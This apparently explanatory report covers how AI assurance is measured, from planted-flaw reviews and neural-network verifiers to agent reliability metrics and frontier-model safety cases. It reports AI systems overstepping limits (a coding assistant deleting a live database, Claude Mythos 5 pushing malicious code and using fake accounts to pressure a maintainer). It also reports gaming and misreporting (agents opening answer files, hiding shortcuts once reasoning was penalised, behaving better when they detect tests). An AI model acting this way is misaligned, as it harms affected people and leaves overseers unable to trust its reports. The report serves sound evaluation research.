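Benchmark organisers could test reviewers of safety cases by planting flaws, as they already do for verification tools. Suppose an organiser hides 20 flaws in a safety case, such as a missing hazard or a test that used the wrong software version, and a review team finds 14. The detection rate is 70 per cent, but with so few flaws the 95 per cent interval runs from about 46 to 88 per cent. Reliably distinguishing a method that detects 70 per cent of flaws from one that detects 80 per cent would take roughly 290 flaws for each method. The planted flaws also have to resemble real ones, which is difficult because an organiser can plant only flaws that somebody has thought of. VNN-COMP has results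 of this kind for proof tools, but comparable results for reviews of whole safety cases are hard to find.

Agreement between assessors is easier to measure than accuracy, because nobody needs to know the right answer. Suppose two assessors each accept 90 of 100 claims and give the same verdict on 86. If each had accepted 90 claims at random, they would still have agreed on 82 on average. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is therefore only (0.86 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. CSET measured how consistently people classified AI systems, but that task is much simpler than judging a safety case. Even assessors who agree closely might be wrong, because they might have trained together and overlook the same things.

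The most useful measure for a manager would be the cost of demonstrating a given failure rate. Neema's briefing gives a cost of $6 billion for 11 billion miles of traditional road testing, or about 55 cents a mile. At that price, it would cost about $150 million to drive the 275 million miles without a death needed to show that a system matches the American fatality rate. A method that combined simulation with 27.5 million miles of driving would save up to $135 million if its assumptions held. The total should include the cost of checking those assumptions, which is easy to leave out. DARPA's target for physical trials is a version of this measure that doesn't include prices.

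The time needed to re-assure a system after an update matters more as releases become more frequent. It could be measured from the day engineers freeze the new software to the day reviewers have restored every affected claim. A company could shorten it by declaring that fewer claims were affected, so an outsider should recheck a few of the supposedly unaffected ones. None of the work on TaxiNet reports this time, although Fremont and colleagues repeated their tests after retraining. A new file format in VNN-COMP could help, because it can express properties involving two networks. A developer could use a verifier to prove that, within a stated range of inputs, the new network's steering never differs from the old one's by more than one degree.

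### When proofs become cheap

The runner-up in VNN-COMP 2026 was Vibecheck, a verifier that two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. It solved 3,108 instances, 56 fewer than the winner, and gave no wrong answers in the main track. It beat some tools that came out of years of research. AI has therefore made at least one assurance method much less work to implement.

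The tools are also getting easier to use. SoSy-Lab's *FM Meets AI* gives AI agents access to more than 60 software verifiers and 20 test generators. The agents can choose tools, run them and interpret the results without a human expert to set the tools up.

AI can also write proofs for a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the previous ones. People then don't need to trust the AI that found the proof, only the checker and the statement it proved. When Vibecheck reports that a property holds, the user still has to trust the whole program. Ladner and colleagues eventually want to require every tool to supply a proof that others can check.

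Proofs that are easier to produce could help most with updates. If a new proof takes an hour of computing instead of a month of an expert's time, a developer can repeat it for every release. Engineers could also verify routine software that they now only test.

A correct proof can rest on an assumption that the real system doesn't meet. Suppose an AI proves that a taxiing aircraft stays within 1.5 metres of the centreline whenever its position estimate is accurate to half a metre. On Păsăreanu and colleagues' images, TaxiNet's average error was nearly 1.2 metres, so the theorem would not apply to much of the aircraft's actual taxiing. The failures Fremont and colleagues found all came from the network, so even a flawless proof about the controller would have prevented none of them.

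A requirement can also omit something that everybody takes for granted. Suppose engineers ask an AI for a controller and a proof that it keeps an aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline, but forget to require that the aircraft reach the gate. If the aircraft starts on the centreline, a controller that never moves it meets the requirement. People make this kind of mistake without AI too, but someone who works on a proof for a month has that long to notice it. When proofs take an hour, reviewers should spend some of the time saved on checking the requirements, for example by asking what absurd behaviour would satisfy them.

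### How much of the 2020 request researchers have met

Benchmarks have advanced further than anything else requested at the 2020 workshops, but mainly for proof tools. VNN-COMP has common formats, independent runs and penalties for wrong answers, but it still lacks a fixed set of problems for comparing one year with the next. Safety arguments, hazard analysis and human review have no benchmarks on a similar scale, which fits Farrell and colleagues' complaint in 2026 that approaches were still hard to compare.

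Some testbeds exist. TaxiNet and similar testbeds gave researchers a common problem, and in 2026 the VNN-COMP organisers published their evaluation platform, so anyone with a suitable server can run the contest themselves. Partial catalogues also exist, including the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal for DARPA's programme and the collection of verifiers that SoSy-Lab's agents use. The workshops wanted more than a list of tools, because a list doesn't show which problems the tools can handle reliably.

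The largest omission from current benchmarks is reference systems whose assurance people already accept. TaxiNet does not qualify, because it was an experiment that failed nearly half its runs. A company could fill this gap by publishing the complete safety case for a simple system, such as a warehouse robot that has worked behind a fence for years, along with the evidence and reviewers' objections. Organisers could then plant flaws in copies of the case and invite teams to find them. They would have to keep some flawed copies secret and reuse them every year, because otherwise teams would prepare for the published flaws and rising scores would reflect that practice.

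## How can assurance be measured for AI agents that act through software?

An AI agent that works on a computer is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a company's database. It reads the state of the task, chooses an action and carries it out through a tool, then repeats these steps until it considers the task finished. Engineers call the surrounding software, which supplies the instructions, tools and limits, a scaffold or harness. Developers usually report a success rate, the share of benchmark tasks the agent completes.

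Suppose a firm uses an agent to pay its invoices, and the agent handles 90 per cent of them correctly in trials. If each payment succeeds independently with that probability, the chance of ten correct payments in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, the firm would need an agent that handles 99.5 per cent of invoices correctly.

A success rate also doesn't show which invoices go wrong. One agent might fail at random on a tenth of its runs. Another might pay every domestic invoice correctly but fail on every foreign one, which might be a tenth of the total. The firm can use the second agent if a person pays the foreign invoices, but no such restriction would help with the first. The rate also counts a late payment and a payment to a fraudster as one failure each.

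### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, set out to measure what a success rate omits. One of the failures that prompted them was an assistant from the company Replit, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to. They took four dimensions from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries, and defined twelve metrics, each running from 0 to 1 (best):

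| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of repeated runs that succeed |
| | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often the agent uses each type of action |
| | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of steps that must change to turn one run's sequence into another's |
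| | Resources | e^(−*v*), where *v* is the average spread in cost, time and so on, as a fraction of the mean |
| Robustness | Faults | Success rate when tools fail, divided by the normal rate (at most 1) |
| | Environment | The same ratio when data formats or tool names change |
| | Wording | The same ratio when somebody rephrases the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
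| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation, in tasks that had one |

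The formula for outcome consistency gives the two invoice agents different scores. The agent that fails at random scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)², or 0.64, while the agent that fails only on foreign invoices scores 1, because it always succeeds or always fails on a given invoice. An agent that failed on every invoice would also score 1, so the metric means little without the success rate.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Consistency averages the scores for outcomes, actions and resources, with the two action metrics combined into one score. Robustness averages its three ratios. Predictability is the Brier score alone, because that already reflects both calibration and discrimination. The top agent in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* scores 0.82 for consistency, 0.94 for robustness and 0.84 for predictability, which gives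 0.87 overall.

### What two years of models showed

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26.

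Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also reworded each task in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20 per cent, and changed the data format. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

Success rates rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Across the 15 agents in the tracker, success rates range from 17 to 80 per cent, but reliability scores only from 0.69 to 0.87.

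That contrast arises partly because even weak agents can score high, which leaves the score less room to rise than a success rate has. The least successful agent gets 0.92 for robustness, because it does almost as badly in normal conditions as in difficult ones, and 0.80 for outcome consistency, because it usually fails.

The separate metrics are better evidence. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Most handled broken tools well, but some did noticeably worse when a user reworded the request.

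Calibration improved in recent models, but discrimination did not improve reliably. The most successful agent in the tracker scores 0.54 for discrimination, where guessing would score 0.5. If the firm asked this agent to flag the invoices it was unsure about, the flags would be almost useless, even if its average confidence was about right.

In late November 2026, the newest models in the tracker were still GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. It had no results for later models such as Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 4 Argon. The finding that reliability lags behind success is therefore well supported for models up to mid-2026 but untested for current ones.

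### Why safety stays out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because the violations that matter most are rare. An agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 per cent would have an excellent average score. They want users to treat safety as a hard constraint, like the separate minimums the hospital set for its delivery robots.

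The safety score itself is still an average, however:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

A low-severity violation counts 0.25 and a high-severity one counts 1. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4 per cent of tasks therefore gets the same score, 0.99, as one that commits a high-severity violation in 1 per cent. In the tracker, the second-ranked agent broke a rule in about 6 per cent of tasks, with an average severity of 0.53, and still scored 0.97. Anyone deciding whether to use an agent needs to see the individual violations. On τ-bench, the most common violations involved wrong charges or refunds.

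The benchmarks are also too small to rule out rare disasters. Running 26 tasks five times each gives 130 runs. By the basic formula for a clean record, 130 runs without a violation would support only the claim that the violation rate is at most 2.3 per cent. Repeated runs of the same tasks are also weaker evidence than runs of 130 different tasks.

### Criticisms of the metrics

A reviewer on PREreview, a site for open reviews of preprints, praised the work but questioned the equal weights. A bank would care far more about rule-breaking than about uneven running costs, and the paper gives little guidance on choosing other weights. The reviewer also pointed out that the benchmarks cover no specialised field such as medicine or law, and that related metrics might count the same strength twice.

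The predictability score partly double-counts accuracy, because the Brier score depends on how often an agent succeeds as well as how well it predicts its own failures. An agent that always states its true average success rate, and so doesn't distinguish the tasks it will fail from the rest, gets a predictability score of 0.75 if it succeeds half the time. If it succeeds 95 per cent of the time, it gets 0.95, although it is no better at spotting its own mistakes.

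The reviewer also objects that the confidence figures come from the agents themselves. Rabanser and colleagues reply that ordinary users of commercial models have no practical alternative, so this is the confidence they would see. Another objection is that the safety scores come from another AI model, GPT-4o, whose reliability as a judge is uncertain. The formula that converts GPT-4o's ratings into scores is also lenient. The judge's instructions class a leak of personal data as high severity, but the formula treats ratings in that band as medium, so they count half as much.

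Outside readers found an error in the preprint's formula for outcome consistency, which gave zero to any task whose runs did not all have the same outcome. A task with four successes in five runs scored 0 and now scores 0.36. The corrected formula gives scores that are slightly too high when there are few runs. With five runs, an agent with a 50% chance of success on each will score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

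The team also found that agents could cheat on GAIA by opening a file that contained the correct answers, and in many cases an agent went straight to a website that hosted them. The final results come from a scaffold that blocks both routes. Rabanser and colleagues tested only one scaffold per benchmark. They also kept the models' randomness as low as the settings allowed, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use.

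### A scorecard beside the success rate

*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* proposes that developers publish a trustworthiness scorecard alongside task success, in the way that they already publish model cards, which are short descriptions of a model and its test results. The scorecard would include the rate of unsafe actions, the severity of violations and the completeness of the audit trail. For the invoice agent it might look like this, with invented numbers:

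| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Task success | 92% of 2,000 varied invoices |
| Outcome consistency over five runs | 0.81 |
| Unsafe actions | Four payments that nobody had authorised |
| Worst violation | £900 to a supplier not on the approved list |
| Audit trail | Reviewers could trace 97% of payments to an order |
| Tested version and limits | Model and scaffold of 1 October; domestic invoices under £5,000 |

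Four unsafe payments in 2,000 runs is a rate of one in 500, but the true rate could be as high as about one in 220, at 95 per cent confidence. The scorecard should give the number of runs so that readers can calculate this limit.

Measuring trust and success on the same runs also helps, because otherwise a developer could report the safety of a cautious version and the success of a bold one. Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026), who work for the company Wajo AI, do this for personal assistants in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*. They count it as a breach of trust when an agent holds back after the user has clearly told it to go ahead, because an agent can avoid unauthorised payments by never paying anybody.

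Some developers will still want a single overall score. *AgentAudit* (2026) combines ten scores and gives security a weight of 0.08, so an agent that scored zero for security and full marks elsewhere would average 92 out of 100. The framework adds a cap to stop good scores from hiding one severe failure.

Even an agent's reported success rate needs checking. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) examined 84 passes that agents had recorded on a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam. They checked whether the benchmark's own grading logic supported the result, whether the agent had done traceable work to reach it, whether the agent had truthfully reported what it finished, and whether the result held up over repeated runs. Only 19 passes met all four criteria. The other 65 are weak evidence that the agent would succeed again, though they may still be correct,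 since a correct answer can fail the repeatability check.

### Audits of developers and safety cases for models

Readers can trust a scorecard only as much as they trust the company that fills it in. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes graded AI Assurance Levels for outside audits of the companies that build the most capable models. The four levels run from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. A level describes how much confidence an audit can justify, not how safe the company is. A company could pass a brief audit at the lowest level and fail a thorough one at the highest, and the public would learn more from the second audit.

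A safety case for a frontier model (one of the most capable models) addresses the more specific question of whether the evidence supports releasing that model. One claim might be that the model gives a novice no significant help in making a biological weapon. The simplest argument for this claim is that the model lacks the ability to help, as shown by tests in which skilled people tried hard to draw it out. If the tests can't rule out the ability, the developer has to argue that safeguards will prevent misuse. Barrett and colleagues made this second kind of argument about taking a dangerous AI function offline within a week.

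Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains much of the material for a safety case. For biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear risks, it covers how an attacker might use the model, whether the model reaches set capability thresholds, and what outside testers found. It also covers whether the model recognised the tests or underperformed on purpose, because an argument that the model is safe since it lacks a capability fails if the model hid that capability during testing.

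The blogger thezvi reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's assessment could not rule out that the model had reached several of the risk thresholds. For those risks, the case for release has to depend on safeguards such as monitoring and restricted access. The blogger also complained that it was often impossible to tell what the published scores meant. Even a 217-page report can leave an assurance gap if it doesn't connect its results to claims.

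### When training spoils the measure

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it to find misconduct. If an agent writes that it will skip a test and report success, a monitor can catch it. But the number of such admissions is especially vulnerable to Goodhart's law as a measure of honesty, because training can change what a model writes without changing what it does.

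*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who counted only the shortcuts it discussed would have reported a large improvement, even though that count had become a worse guide to the model's conduct.

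Google uses this example to explain why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. For assurance, developers should likewise keep some measures out of training and compare them with a record of what the agent did. An auditor of the invoice agent could check bank transactions against orders without reading the agent's reasoning. If admitted shortcuts fell but unexplained payments did not, the auditor would know that counting admitted shortcuts had stopped working as a measure.

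### When a model recognises the test

Unlike a car on a test track, a language model may behave differently when it is being tested, because it can detect signs that its situation is artificial and act on them.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing how well models could break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. The models had internet access and ran without the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept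 it. No real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the scenario in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too. But it also attacked frequently in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, and they advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

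Recognising tests can also make an agent look safer than it is. Suppose two versions of an agent both misbehave in 40 per cent of runs when they take the situation to be real, and in 5 per cent when they suspect a test. The old version suspects a test in 20 per cent of test runs and the new one in 60 per cent. The old version would then misbehave in 33 per cent of test runs and the new one in 19 per cent. The developer would see the rate of misbehaviour fall by more than two-fifths, although the two versions would behave identically in real use.

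Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of simulated runs, down from roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they realised they were being tested. The rates alone do not show which explanation is right, since either would lower them.

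Evaluators could report the rate separately for runs where the model mentions a test and runs where it doesn't. This would help only with suspicions that the model expresses. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests. The share was higher in scenarios about resisting shutdown, where an accurate result matters most. A better check is to compare test results with records of ordinary use, as Waymo's predictions can be checked against its service record.

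### How agents differ from vehicles

Reliability usually means the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues explain why nobody can yet apply this definition to agents in general. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, so people disagree about what counts as a failure. It may also encounter any website, tool or instruction, so there is no fixed mix of tasks for calculating a failure rate. Agents also have no agreed operational design domain, unlike a car that drives only in certain cities and weather.

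A firm can set an operating domain for its own agent. An invoice agent's domain might be domestic invoices under £5,000 from approved suppliers, and the payment system could enforce those limits whatever the agent tried to do. The agent, or a separate monitor, would still have to notice less obvious departures from the domain, such as a supplier that has started to combine several orders in one invoice. If a person approves each payment, the agent does not need to be as reliable, provided that the person actually checks the invoices.

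Agents also lack a settled human baseline. Police records let Waymo compare its cars with human drivers, but there is no comparable public record of how often bookkeepers pay the wrong supplier. The firm could count its own past errors, but that figure might not apply to a firm with messier accounts. The agent may also make kinds of mistakes that a bookkeeper never would.

The models underneath agents also change quickly. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all released new models between the preprint by Rabanser and colleagues and its final version. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its agent pays the wrong supplier at most once in 1,000 invoices, the firm would need about 3,000 payments without such an error. That would take ten months at 300 invoices a month, and the provider may well have replaced the model by then. The drop from 80 to 30 per cent between two versions of Mythos shows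 how much a replacement can change.

On the other hand, software is much easier to test repeatedly than a car. The firm could copy its accounts, replay 3,000 old invoices in a day, and repeat this for every new model. It would have to make sure the new model had not seen the answers, that the copy resembled this year's invoices as well as last year's, and that the agent could not tell the copy from the real bank. As with recorded driving, a replay can't show how others would have reacted, such as how a supplier would have answered an email that the old agent never sent.
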